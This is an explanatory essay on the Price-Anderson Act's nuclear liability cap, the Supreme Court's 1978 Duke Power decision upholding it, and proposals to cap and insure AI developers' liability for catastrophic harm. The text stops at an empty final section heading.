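# Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group and Limits on AI Developers' Liability for Catastrophic Harm

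## How US law caps and funds liability for nuclear accidents

In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the Price-Anderson Act, the statute that governs who pays after a nuclear accident. Congress passed the Act in 1957 to get a private nuclear power industry started. The Act caps the total damages payable for one accident and arranges in advance for money to pay victims up to that cap. It now comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because companies that build the most capable AI models may one day cause more harm than they could pay for. Some writers want to copy the nuclear arrangement, while others treat it as a warning. A cap on liability for a catastrophe can be constitutional and still be bad policy.

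Without a special statute, accident victims rely on tort law, which lets people sue for harm that someone else has caused. They usually sue for negligence, which requires proving that the defendant's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. For some unusually dangerous activities, courts apply strict liability, under which the defendant pays for the harm it caused even if it took every reasonable precaution. Neither rule helps much when the defendant runs out of money. If a utility with $1 billion in assets and insurance caused $10 billion of damage, its victims could collect at most ten cents on the dollar, even if they won every case. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the full damages a court could award. In 1978, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that a large nuclear accident might exhaust the resources of a utility or parts manufacturer at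 an early stage.

### Why Congress stepped in

In 1946 Congress had expected nuclear power to be a government monopoly. It changed course in 1954 and let private companies build and own reactors under federal license. A consortium developed an experimental plant, but profits looked uncertain and the risks large. Private insurers offered only about $60 million of cover. Industry spokesmen told Congress that a major accident was extremely unlikely, and also that they would have to leave the field unless a law limited what they might owe. Equipment suppliers took the same position as the power companies, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's report to Congress of 2021, a late draft of which accompanies Chairman Hanson's *Response Sheet* (2021). (The commission, or NRC, licenses reactors today. Its predecessor was the Atomic Energy Commission.)

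Nobody had a sound estimate of the damage a reactor could do. *Promise, Peril, and Procedure* (Dobbins 2019) recounts how Senator Clinton Anderson and James Ramey, a senior congressional staffer, settled on $500 million as the government's share because it was halfway between zero and a billion. A scientific paper then gave the number some support. It estimated that a full release would cause $56 million to $220 million in damage for a reactor somewhat smaller than the commercial ones Congress expected, which scaled up to about $500 million. In 1957, a study for the Atomic Energy Commission put the upper limit for property damage alone at $7 billion, but Congress kept the $500 million figure. Anderson admitted that he had been looking for "some figure which would not frighten the country or the Congress to death."

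### The parts of the Act

The first part is compulsory insurance. The U.S. Code's title *The Public Health and Welfare* requires the owner of a large reactor to arrange as much liability insurance as private sources will provide at reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies, writes all of these policies, so that many firms share a risk that none would want to take alone. Ordinary property and liability policies in the United States exclude nuclear accidents, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains, so a plant's neighbors cannot claim on their home insurance.

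Congress supplemented the insurance with an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover another's liability. The government would pay up to $500 million per accident once the insurance ran out. The indemnity covered the plant's owner and any other company that might be liable, such as a pump supplier. The American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which defends the Act, calls this "omnibus" coverage and notes that a victim need not sue several companies. The effect is close to that of exclusive liability, a rule that places all liability for an accident on one party. However, a supplier can still be legally liable under the Act, and the plant's coverage pays on its behalf.

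In 1957 the Act capped liability at $560 million, about $5 billion in 2019 dollars, which was the sum of the $60 million of insurance and the $500 million of indemnity. All the victims of one accident could together recover at most that amount from everyone the Act protected.

The 1957 law set how much money would be available but left state law to decide who could claim it, and many states still required proof of fault. *Public Law 89-645* (1966) addressed this with a waiver of defenses, which makes the industry give up legal defenses after a serious accident. The waiver applies only if the commission finds that the accident was an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", meaning a substantial release of radioactive material beyond the site that has caused, or probably will cause, substantial damage there. No court can review that decision. After such a finding, clauses in the owner's insurance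 policy and indemnity agreement bar the industry from arguing that it was careful, that the victim was partly at fault, or that it has immunity as a charity or public body. They also bar it from objecting that the suit came too late, provided the victim sued within three years of learning of the injury and its cause.

In the 1966 version, that last protection expired ten years after the accident, though some cancers can take longer than that to appear. Congress extended the limit to twenty years in 1975, and the current text has no outer limit.

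Claimants must still prove their injury or loss, its amount, and that the released radioactive material caused it. In illness cases, causation is likely to be the hardest of these to prove, since a cancer that follows radiation exposure may look like any other. The waiver frees claimants from having to prove fault, much as strict liability would. Congress chose a contractual waiver over a federal strict-liability statute because it thought a waiver would interfere less with state tort law.

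Retrospective premiums came next, through the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-197* (1975). A retrospective premium is a payment that every reactor owner owes only after an accident at any covered reactor exceeds the first layer of insurance. Congress set it at between $2 million and $5 million per reactor. An owner in Oregon would thus help pay for an accident in South Carolina. Under a rule dating from 1965, each dollar of private cover above $60 million took a dollar off the government's share, so for any accident that reached the cap:

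government's share = $560 million − (insurance + retrospective premiums)

At the time of the *Duke Power* decision, 63 reactors were in private operation. At $5 million per reactor, their owners would have paid $315 million. Private insurance had grown to $140 million, which left the government to cover the remaining $105 million of the $560 million total. Because that total had not changed, the new premiums reduced the government's share without increasing the compensation available to victims.

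In the same 1975 law, Congress promised that if damages exceeded the cap, it would review the accident and take "whatever action is deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public." In 1988 it restated the goal as full and prompt compensation and added a timetable. Once a court finds that damages may exceed the cap, the president has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the excess, at least one compensation plan, and suggested sources of funding, which can include a new levy on the industry. The Senate has a fast-track procedure for voting on a plan, but senators don't have to approve one, and Dobbins notes that the statute leaves unclear whether anyone could enforce the promise in court.

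The 1966 law also let defendants or the commission move every lawsuit over an extraordinary nuclear occurrence to the federal court in the district of the accident. Congress extended this to all nuclear incidents in 1988. The judge still applies the state's tort law unless it conflicts with the Act. Having a single court is useful when money is limited, because otherwise the first people to win judgments could empty the fund. If the court finds that damages may exceed the cap, total payments cannot exceed 15 percent of the cap without its approval. Any plan for dividing the rest must set aside money for injuries that may not appear for years.

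### Who pays now

The government no longer owed anything for accidents at large reactors after November 1982, when the commission licensed the 80th such reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, and ordinary insurance now supplied the other $160 million needed to reach the $560 million cap. The cap then began to rise, because Congress had provided in 1975 that it would equal the private cover once that cover passed $560 million. Congress later raised the premiums steeply, and by 1988 the total cover had reached about $7 billion.

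The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the amounts as of February 2025. Each plant site carries $500 million of primary insurance. Above that, each reactor's owner owes up to $158.0 million in retrospective premiums, or $165.9 million with a 5 percent surcharge. With the surcharge, premiums for the 95 reactors in the pool total up to about $15.8 billion. Adding the accident site's $500 million gives a cap of about $16.3 billion. The NRC's July 2025 figures agree, and show that the pool consists of 94 operating reactors and one unit at San Onofre in California that still participates.

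Most of this money would be collected only after an accident. Owners pay regular premiums only for the primary layer, on average about $1.1 million a year for a site with one reactor. After an accident, they would pay for the second layer in installments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor per year, or about $2.3 billion a year from the whole industry. At that rate an owner would need more than six years to pay in full. If claims came in faster, the NRC could ask Congress to advance the money, or borrow from the Treasury with congressional approval, and repay it from the premiums. The yearly limit is meant to keep the owners solvent. The draft report that Hanson approved as chairman concluded that the companies it examined could afford between $20 million and $50 million a year, and that above $50 million the smaller ones, and those with several reactors, might not be able to pay. The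 pool spreads the risk that one owner is judgment-proof, but it depends on the other owners still being in business and able to pay.

Under current rules, the operator of a power reactor below 100 megawatts must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance and owes no retrospective premiums. The government still covers damages above the insurance, up to the original $560 million. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each. Together they would produce as much power as some large reactors, yet a single policy of at most $74 million would meet the insurance requirement for all of them. In the *2021 Report to Congress on the Price-Anderson Act* (Doane, 2021), the NRC's staff raised this as a possible inequity but thought the agency could fix it by regulation.

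In 2024, Congress extended the Price-Anderson Act's expiry date by 40 years, to December 31, 2065. That date limits the NRC's authority to bring newly licensed reactors into the system. Reactors already in the system stay covered for as long as they operate.

### What the cap would mean after a large accident

The most common comparison is with Fukushima, the Japanese plant where an earthquake and tsunami led to radioactive releases from three reactors in 2011. Dobbins cites an estimate by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers that the disaster cost roughly $500 billion. If an American accident cost as much, the guaranteed $16.3 billion would cover about 3 percent of the losses, and any further compensation would depend on Congress.

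That comparison overstates the gap for two reasons. First, the $500 billion figure estimates the total cost of the disaster, whereas the Act covers legal claims by the public and excludes damage to the plant itself. Estimates closer to the public's claims alone are much lower. Second, the Congressional Research Service calculates that if three reactors at one US site released radiation together, as at Fukushima, the limit would be $47.8 billion, because each owner would owe a premium for each of the three.

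| Estimate of damage | Amount | Share under a $16.3 billion cap | Share under a $47.8 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst US accident modeled, offsite costs (Hanson) | $56.8 billion | 29% | n/a |
| Fukushima, offsite cleanup and compensation only (Dobbins) | about $77 billion | 21% | 62% |
| Fukushima, damages to the public (Congressional Research Service) | over $90 billion | at most 18% | at most 53% |
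| Fukushima, damages (Hanson) | over $200 billion | at most 8% | at most 24% |
| Fukushima, total cost (Dobbins) | about $500 billion | 3% | 10% |

The first row comes from plant owners' risk assessments, which the NRC collected from license renewal applications. Each owner modeled its most extreme accident, and the results ranged from $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion. The cap would cover the full amount at the low end, so the 3 percent figure is best read as the bottom of a wide range. However, every Fukushima estimate in the table exceeds both limits.

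Most US experience with paying claims for nuclear accidents comes from Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania where a reactor partly melted down on March 28, 1979. The insurers responded well, sending representatives the next day and opening an office two days later. By April 2 they had advanced money to 2,400 people. They paid about $1.2 million in living expenses to 3,170 claimants who had left the area, and more than $92,000 in lost wages to 636 people. A class-action settlement in 1981 added $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. The last lawsuit ended in 2003. In total, the insurers paid about $71 million, including $42 million to claimants and $29 million for expenses.

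This is good evidence that insurers can get small sums to evacuees quickly, but poor evidence of how the system would handle a disaster, because the accident caused no detectable health effects and cost about half of the $140 million in primary insurance available at the time. An accident with $200 billion of damage would cost nearly 3,000 times as much. No accident since has exceeded the primary layer either, so the industry has never had to collect a retrospective premium and Congress has never had to act on its promise. Between 1957 and 2018, the insurers handled claims from 243 alleged incidents and paid about $522 million in losses and expenses, roughly the amount of primary insurance a single site carries today.

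## What the Supreme Court decided in 1978 and why

Opponents challenged the Price-Anderson Act before any accident had tested it. In 1973 the Carolina Environmental Study Group, along with a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned nuclear plants, sued the Duke Power Company and the federal agency that licensed reactors. Duke was building the McGuire plant about 17 miles northwest of Charlotte, North Carolina, and the Catawba plant about as far to the southwest, in South Carolina. About one and a half million people lived within 50 miles of each. The neighbors also contested a construction permit, but another court upheld the permits while their suit was pending. That left only a request for a declaration that the act's $560 million cap on liability violated the Constitution. They asked for no damages and no order to stop construction.

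Judge McMillan heard four days of evidence in 1976 and ruled for the neighbors in March 1977. In his opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977), he found that the cap violated due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary deprivation of life, liberty or property. He objected that the cap bore no rational relation to the losses an accident could cause, that it encouraged irresponsibility about safety, and that victims got nothing in exchange for the claims they lost.

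McMillan also held that the Act denied victims the equal protection of the laws, because the people who happened to live in the path of the fallout would bear the losses from a disaster while the whole country gained from nuclear power. He suggested that Congress could require all the power companies to share the cost of those losses, or could cover it from the Treasury. Congress had already created an industry pool in 1975, but without raising the cap.

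The case went straight to the U.S. Supreme Court, which reversed McMillan's decision in June 1978. All nine justices voted to reverse, but only six, led by Chief Justice Burger, ruled on whether the cap was constitutional.

### Why the neighbors could sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has a personal stake in the outcome, a requirement called standing. The neighbors had to show a real injury, trace it to the Act, and show that a favorable ruling would probably remedy it. Their main complaint, that the cap would leave them unpaid after an accident, was hard to use as a basis for standing because the accident might never happen. The Court relied instead on the effects of the plants' normal operation, which would release small amounts of radiation and discharge warm water into two lakes that people used for recreation. McMillan had found that large areas of lake water would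 reach 95 degrees Fahrenheit or more in hot weather.

The injuries would come from the plants rather than from the Act itself, so the neighbors also had to show that the plants depended on the Act. McMillan found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish or run them without it. The industry's threats to leave the field dated from 1956 and 1957. By 1975 the large companies were less definite about leaving, but some suppliers were demanding the right to cancel their contracts if the cap lapsed. A Duke vice president, W. S. Lee, testified that he would recommend going ahead without the Act, but would first have to see how many suppliers dropped out. The Court accepted McMillan's finding because it was not clearly wrong. It also rejected the argument that the government would have built reactors itself if private companies had refused, because private companies were building these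 plants.

In *Price-Anderson Act under Attack*, written before the ruling, Earley (1978) thought this evidence too weak. He agreed that the industry could not have started without the Act. By 1975, however, companies had invested heavily in nuclear power and had a good safety record, and a government staff study had found no consensus that they would stop building without it. Lee's testimony gives Earley some support, but Duke had also told Congress that one major supplier wanted a cancellation clause, so the finding was defensible but far from certain.

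The finding that gave the neighbors standing also weakened their case against the cap. Congress needed a rational reason for the cap, and its reason was that private companies would not build reactors without one. The neighbors could hardly dispute this, because their standing depended on it, and Burger noted that neither they nor McMillan did. Congress also needed much less proof than the neighbors did, because it only had to have reasonable grounds for thinking that companies would not build. If Earley was right about the evidence, the neighbors should have lost for lack of standing, but Congress's reason for the cap would probably still have been rational.

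Three justices would have dismissed the case without deciding whether the cap was valid. Justice Stewart saw no connection between the temperature of a lake and a limit on compensation for an accident that had not happened. Justice Rehnquist, joined by Justice Stevens, thought the trial court had no jurisdiction because the neighbors' real dispute was with Duke under North Carolina tort law, and the Act would matter only if Duke raised it as a defense. The majority answered that the neighbors had a claim against the NRC, since the cap took effect only once the commission signed an indemnity agreement with a plant's owner. Stevens added, "We are not statesmen; we are judges," and objected that the majority had in effect given the country legal advice.

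*Judges as Statesmen* (1978), a comment on the ruling in Environmental Law Reporter, largely sided with the three justices. It pointed out that the majority had carefully chosen which injury to base standing on. The risk of an uncompensated accident would have matched the constitutional claim but might have made the suit premature, whereas the heating of the lakes was an immediate injury with almost no connection to the claim. The comment argued that the Court had bent the rules on standing to reach a question it wanted to settle. That is a fair criticism of how the majority reached the question, but it does not apply to the due-process reasoning, from which no justice dissented.

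### Economic regulation and the choice of $560 million

The neighbors asked the Court to examine the Act more closely than it usually examines business laws, because lives and health were at stake. Burger refused, calling the cap "a classic example of an economic regulation". He therefore applied rational-basis review, which required the neighbors to prove that Congress had acted arbitrarily and irrationally. He thought the Act's far-reaching consequences gave the Court more reason to defer to Congress.

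Most of the decision follows from this step, because after it any reasonable doubt about the facts counted in Congress's favor. Burger classified the law by what Congress was trying to achieve. A judge who started from what victims stood to lose might have asked for a stronger justification. Dobbins argues for closer review on a different ground. He says the Act replaces so many ordinary court procedures at once that judges should check whether the changes conceal bias or an irrational policy. Even so, he considers the 1978 decision a largely unremarkable use of the law at the time.

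Unlike McMillan, who had compared the cap with the damage an accident might do, the Court compared it with Congress's purpose of getting private companies to build reactors. Earley had argued for the same test, noting that courts had upheld other laws with limits that nobody could derive from a formula. Burger conceded that any figure would be arbitrary in that sense, because no one could know how large the losses might be. But Congress had treated $560 million as a "starting point", and he did not think such arbitrariness made a law invalid.

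This is a good answer to someone who thinks the cap should have been $600 million, but on its own it could justify a cap of $5 million equally well. Burger therefore also relied on the extremely low probability of a loss above the cap and on Congress's promise to act if one occurred.

### How unlikely a larger loss was

In footnote 28, the Court cited the odds of an accident from the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC had published in 1975. The study estimated the chance of an accident with about $100 million in property damage at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), and the chance of a $14 billion accident at 1 in 1 billion. The cap would cover 4 percent of the $14 billion loss. The footnote gives only these two estimates, but McMillan's opinion also includes those for accidents of intermediate size.

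| Chance per reactor-year | Chance per year with 100 reactors | Early deaths | Property damage | Share the $560 million cap would cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200 | under 1 | under $0.1 billion | 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 or fewer | $0.9 billion | 62% |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 | 110 | $3 billion | 19% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 900 | $8 billion | 7% |
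| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 3,300 | $14 billion | 4% |

The second row matters most for the cap, because property damage alone exceeds $560 million there. An accident of that size is a thousand times more likely than the $14 billion one. If 100 reactors each ran for 40 years, the study's figures would imply about a 1 in 250 chance of at least one loss above the cap.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviewed the study and found it too optimistic about health effects, evacuation and the chance of a release. The EPA concluded that the study had understated the risk by a factor of between one and several hundred. If accidents above the cap were 100 times more likely than the study estimated, the chance of at least one over those 40 years would be about one in three. This is only a rough illustration, because the EPA's range covers the severity of accidents as well as their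 frequency.

Duke's lawyer, Steve Griffith, told the justices that operating experience limited how wrong the study could be. He cited about 1,000 reactor-years of operation worldwide without damage to the public, according to the transcript of the oral argument in *Duke Power Company v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (U.S. Supreme Court, 1978). The neighbors' expert had put the study's error at around a factor of ten and thought a much larger error would be inconsistent with that record. This is useful evidence about how often reactor cores melt, but much weaker evidence about how much damage a meltdown would cause.

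McMillan had declined to choose between the experts' odds ("The court is not a bookie") and found that a loss above the cap was a real possibility. The Supreme Court upheld the cap without needing to reject that finding. It cited the EPA's review and assumed that the fund might fall short, but held that Congress could reasonably rely on the official estimates. The premise therefore holds as a description of what Congress was entitled to believe in the 1970s, but is weaker as a claim about the true risk. Dobbins doubts that the ruling's assumptions still support it after the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

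### What the promise by Congress was worth

The Court thought Congress would probably keep its 1975 promise because Congress had helped disaster victims before without having promised to. It had provided full compensation after the Teton Dam collapsed in Idaho. It had also paid victims of the 1947 fertilizer explosion at Texas City, even though the Court had ruled that the government owed them nothing. However, Congress did not pass the Texas City law until 1955.

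At oral argument, Griffith conceded that one Congress cannot bind the next. A justice then asked whether a bare statement of good intentions would be enough if the Constitution required giving victims something in exchange for their lost claims. Griffith said it would not.

Dobbins concludes that victims almost certainly could not enforce the promise, because the Constitution gives Congress control over federal spending and the Act does not name an amount that a judge could order Congress to pay. He calls the swap "a rather poor trade", though he expects that Congress would face great political pressure to help. McMillan had been equally skeptical, writing that the idea would appeal to Mr. Micawber, the Dickens character who always trusts that something will turn up.

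Past relief laws are decent evidence that Congress would act, so its promise helps to show that $560 million was a rational starting point. The promise is much less convincing as compensation for lost claims, yet the Court used it for that purpose too. Earley would have left the question of uncompensated losses until after an accident, when judges could see what Congress had done. The Court replied that an accident would not clarify the legal questions, and that waiting would leave both the neighbors and the industry in doubt.

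### Whether the cap encouraged carelessness

Burger rejected McMillan's finding that the cap encouraged irresponsibility because the Act did not weaken the licensing process and because a utility would suffer perhaps the largest losses in an accident at its own plant. The second reason is strong in Duke's case, since McGuire reportedly cost about $1 billion, nearly twice the cap. An expert had also testified that Duke could pay only about $200 million in damages before becoming insolvent, so the threat of paying more would have added little to its reasons for care. Earley noted that McMillan had no evidence that the cap had led to lax safety practices.

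A company that makes pumps or valves, unlike the plant's owner, would not lose the plant in an accident, and the Act's coverage would pay any claims against it. For such suppliers, Burger's argument depends mostly on licensing. McMillan had also objected that the cap applies even if gross negligence or willful conduct causes the accident, and Burger did not answer that objection.

### The substitute for tort claims

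The neighbors also argued that due process entitled them to a substitute remedy, something of value in return for the right to sue for their full losses. The Court doubted this, citing in footnote 32 earlier rulings that nobody has a vested right in a rule of the common law, the body of judge-made law that includes most tort claims. Legislatures had often limited liability, including that of shipowners and of airlines on international flights. McMillan had pointed out that airline passengers can choose not to fly, while a reactor's neighbors have no such choice. The Court left open whether the Constitution requires a substitute, because it found that the Act provided "a reasonably just substitute."

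The Court relied mainly on *New York Central Railroad v. White* (1917), which had upheld a workers' compensation law. Under that law, injured workers could recover less than before, but they received moderate compensation for every injury without having to prove negligence. Burger thought this logic applied even more strongly to the Price-Anderson Act, because its fund would usually pay victims more than they could collect in court. Duke's $200 million and the $140 million of available insurance came to $340 million, while the Act guaranteed $560 million. Victims of a very large accident would therefore receive more under the Act, at least if they could not also collect from a large manufacturer.

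That comparison assumes the plants would exist without the Act, but the neighbors had standing only because the plants probably would not have been built without it. The neighbors argued that a law could not compensate them for a danger it had created. In footnote 33, the Court answered that they had never had a constitutional right to be free of nuclear power. They had only the right to sue over any harm it did them, so the Act had to replace only that right. This answer makes the two parts of the opinion consistent, but it also means the Court never asked whether the neighbors were better off with the Act than without it.

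McMillan and the Court also disagreed about the value of the waiver of defenses. McMillan thought it worthless because North Carolina courts already imposed strict liability for blasting and would surely do the same for reactors. The Court thought this speculative, because no such nuclear case had arisen, and noted that strict liability has exceptions for natural disasters and acts of third parties. Earley cites a case that supports the Court, in which a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to damage from a nuclear weapons test. The waiver therefore had some value to victims, even if McMillan's prediction was reasonable.

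The comparison with workers' compensation is weakest on the amount each person receives. As McMillan noted, an injured worker's payment does not shrink when other people are also hurt, but a share of a fixed fund does. Griffith told the justices that 5,000 claimants could receive up to $112,000 each. The worst case in the Reactor Safety Study involved about 48,000 early deaths and illnesses, which would leave less than $12,000 for each, even if none of the fund went to property damage. Burger treated this objection as a restatement of the claim that $560 million was too little, which he had already rejected. He also considered the process fairer because a court would supervise the fund.

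### Equal protection and takings

The neighbors had dropped their equal-protection argument on appeal because it repeated the due-process one, but Burger rejected it anyway. He reasoned that encouraging private nuclear power was enough to justify treating victims of nuclear accidents differently from other victims, and that Congress's other options for spreading the cost did not matter.

The neighbors also made a separate claim under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. They argued that a nuclear accident would destroy their property with no assurance of payment. In footnote 39, the Court declined to decide whether such an accident would count as a taking. It read the Act as leaving in place the Tucker Act, an older law that lets people seek money from the federal government for takings. The neighbors had conceded that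 their claim failed if they could still use that law. After an accident, property owners with losses above the cap could therefore still seek compensation from the government, but they would have to persuade a court that the government had taken their property. The Solicitor General, arguing for the government, had already told the justices that the Act took nothing because it only regulated property that belonged to someone else.

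## Whether AI developers' liability should be capped as nuclear operators' is

The Supreme Court held that Congress could cap liability for nuclear accidents. Whether lawmakers should also cap AI developers' liability is a policy question, and it now matters in practice because the Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make AI's creators "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*).

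The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. For a sense of scale, Friedman's *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025) cites estimates of $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion in US costs from the coronavirus pandemic. Insurance would currently add little. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. That would pay for about a quarter of 1 percent of the damage from a disaster like Katrina. An AI developer can therefore be judgment-proof even under strict liability, and once an accident is large enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no further financial reason to limit the damage.

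### The case for a high cap

Cristian Trout, who now works for an AI insurance company, argues for copying the nuclear arrangement directly. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes special rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the amount of damage, the type of technical failure, the kind of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as the power grid). Frontier developers would be strictly liable, though they could still argue that a claimant had wrongfully caused the harm or failed to limit it. Liability would be exclusive, so victims could not collect from a business that had merely used the model. The law would cap total liability and require developers to carry insurance.

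Trout argues that a liability cap set well above developers' means, with compulsory insurance, would improve on the present position. He answers the objection that a cap favors developers by arguing that insolvency already limits what they pay. He adds that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap, and he thinks that a cap much above about $200 billion would make developers do less work without making them more careful.

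The point about insolvency is sound, but it supports compulsory insurance better than it supports a cap on liability. An insurance policy can have its own ceiling, so Congress could require $200 billion of insurance and still let victims pursue the developer's other assets. The insurer's maximum payout would be the same with or without a liability cap, and the cap would mainly protect those other assets. Trout also argues that AI's benefits to the wider public justify keeping premiums affordable, but a ceiling on the policy would also keep them affordable.

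Trout offers $200 billion only as an example, without data on how safety spending responds to liability. If a higher figure led developers to take less risk, that could be good, because the public would otherwise bear the remaining losses.

Exclusive liability is harder to transfer from reactors to AI. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) points out that both the developer and the user shape a model's behavior. Trout relies on research suggesting that developers can usually prevent harm most cheaply, and that users have less influence as models become more autonomous. That may be right for a model that escapes everyone's control, but it is less convincing when a company gives an AI agent access to its payment systems and then fails to supervise it.

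### What a cap does to the value of a precaution

An invented example shows why the size of the cap matters. Suppose a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a $500 billion accident, and a precaution would cut that to 0.5 percent. The precaution's value to society is the fall in probability multiplied by the loss:

0.5% × $500 billion = $2.5 billion

Its value to the developer depends on how much of the loss the developer or its insurer would have to pay.

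| Arrangement | Most that victims could collect | Value of the precaution to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| No cap, no insurance, $50 billion in assets | $50 billion | $0.25 billion |
| $20 billion cap | $20 billion | $0.1 billion |
| $200 billion cap, fully insured | $200 billion | $1 billion |

If the precaution cost $600 million, the developer would take the precaution only under the $200 billion cap. The $20 billion cap is worse than no cap, because the developer could have paid $50 billion without it. A cap of $16.3 billion, the current nuclear figure, would be slightly worse than the $20 billion cap.

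The example assumes that a court would certainly hold the developer liable for the whole loss, that the developer considers only the average cost, and that it loses only what it pays in damages or premiums. In *Duke Power*, the Court noted that a utility also stood to lose heavily from an accident at its own plant. An AI developer might keep its data centers but lose its customers, and that potential loss would make the precaution worth more in every row.

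The last row also depends on the insurer noticing the precaution. Its expected payout would fall from $2 billion to $1 billion, and the example assumes that the premium would fall by the same amount. If the premium stayed the same, the precaution would be worth nothing to the developer, less than if it had no insurance at all. Between those extremes:

value to the developer = share of the risk reduction that the premium reflects × 0.5% × cap

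With a $200 billion cap, the premium would have to reflect at least a quarter of the reduction to match the uninsured developer's $0.25 billion incentive. If it reflected less, compulsory insurance could make developers less careful, though a large deductible would help because the developer would still pay the first part of any loss. Victims would be better compensated in either case, since they could collect up to $200 billion instead of $50 billion.

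### Whether a cap subsidizes risk

Opponents of caps object that a company keeps the profits of a dangerous activity while other people bear the losses above the cap. Economists have tried to measure this subsidy for nuclear power, with very different results. Dubin and Rothwell, in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power through Price-Anderson Liability Limit* (1990), inferred the risk of large accidents from insurance prices and put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million under the 1988 rules. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in a 1998 comment on that paper, corrected the later figure to about $2.3 million. The Congressional Budget Office, in *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), estimated about $600,000, less than 1 percent of the cost of power from a new plant.

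The highest estimate for the period after 1988 is therefore more than 30 times the lowest. Any such estimate depends on the odds of accidents that have almost never happened, and those odds are even less certain for AI.

A high cap backed by full insurance is a subsidy compared with unlimited liability that someone could pay, but it reduces the subsidy that insolvency already provides. If the developer in the example did not take the precaution and had no insurance, victims would go without $450 billion in 1 percent of cases, an expected uncovered loss of $4.5 billion. That expected loss would be $3 billion under the $200 billion cap with full insurance and $4.8 billion under the $20 billion cap.

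This defense fails if the developer could pay more than the cap, and some frontier developers are now very rich. For a company that could pay $300 billion, a $200 billion cap would reduce the value of the precaution from $1.5 billion to $1 billion.

Market value is a poor guide to what victims could collect, though, because it reflects investors' hopes for future profits, which would probably collapse after a catastrophe, just as the claims arrived. Lenders might also be paid from the company's assets before victims. CSIS notes that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet and was reportedly considering using investors' money for later ones. The settlement shows that a developer can pay far more than its insurance would cover, but it is less than 1 percent of $200 billion. If legislators required insurance without capping liability, they would not have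 to guess how much each developer could pay.

### Whether insurers could price and reduce the risk

In 2024 Trout expected insurers to make developers safer. With no record of past catastrophes, insurers would need to study how one could happen and monitor the developers. They would probably have to pool their money, and a pool without competitors would have good reason to fund safety research. Compulsory premiums would also turn a remote risk into a definite cost for developers. Trout thinks this matters because the most successful developers may be the ones that most underestimate the danger.

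He points to American Nuclear Insurers, whose engineers regularly inspect reactors, and to a nuclear insurance mutual (a customer-owned insurer) whose members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which also inspects plants. When the institute's warnings about one utility were ignored, it took them to the utility's board and the NRC, and the company's two top executives lost their jobs. However, the institute is an industry body, not an insurer, and a federal agency was licensing the reactors throughout. The episode shows that peer pressure can work alongside regulation, but it is weak evidence of what insurance can do on its own.

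Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, is more cautious. Insurance gives a company less reason to be careful, which economists call moral hazard, and insurers reduce harm only if their efforts more than make up for this. Critics have found that some insurers underpriced policies to win business or encouraged customers to hide information. Trout sees the most potential for insurers to reduce harm from catastrophes that strike outsiders, because customers punish a company less for those than for a faulty product.

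For AI, he now recommends an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks at a few major developers. Ideally, a single specialized mutual would provide the cover. He would bar "pure captives", insurers owned by the company they insure, which keep the risk within the same business. He doubts this would happen without a carefully designed law. His case for a cap therefore depends on a second reform that may be harder to get right. A broader requirement that developers could meet by buying any insurance from any insurer could leave them no more careful than before.

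The present market is far from what Trout wants. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that more than 60 insurance groups applied in 2026 to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. Insurers cannot estimate the largest possible loss or how often losses will occur, and they cannot see how their customers use AI. A single flawed model could also harm thousands of businesses at once, whereas insurers normally count on most customers having no claim in a given year.

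The insurance-law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey consider the general worry exaggerated. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a separate market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks. They may well be right about everyday losses, but a $50 million policy would have to be 4,000 times larger to reach $200 billion. After more than six decades, nuclear insurers still provide only $500 million per site.

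Victims may also find it hard to show who caused an AI accident. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) explains that responsibility could fall on the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customized it or the user who gave it a task. Exclusive liability would settle which of them pays, but victims would still have to prove that the model caused their losses. A radioactive release usually has an obvious source, whereas investigators of a cyberattack may not know which model the attackers used, or whether they used one.

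### Who would pay for losses above the insurance

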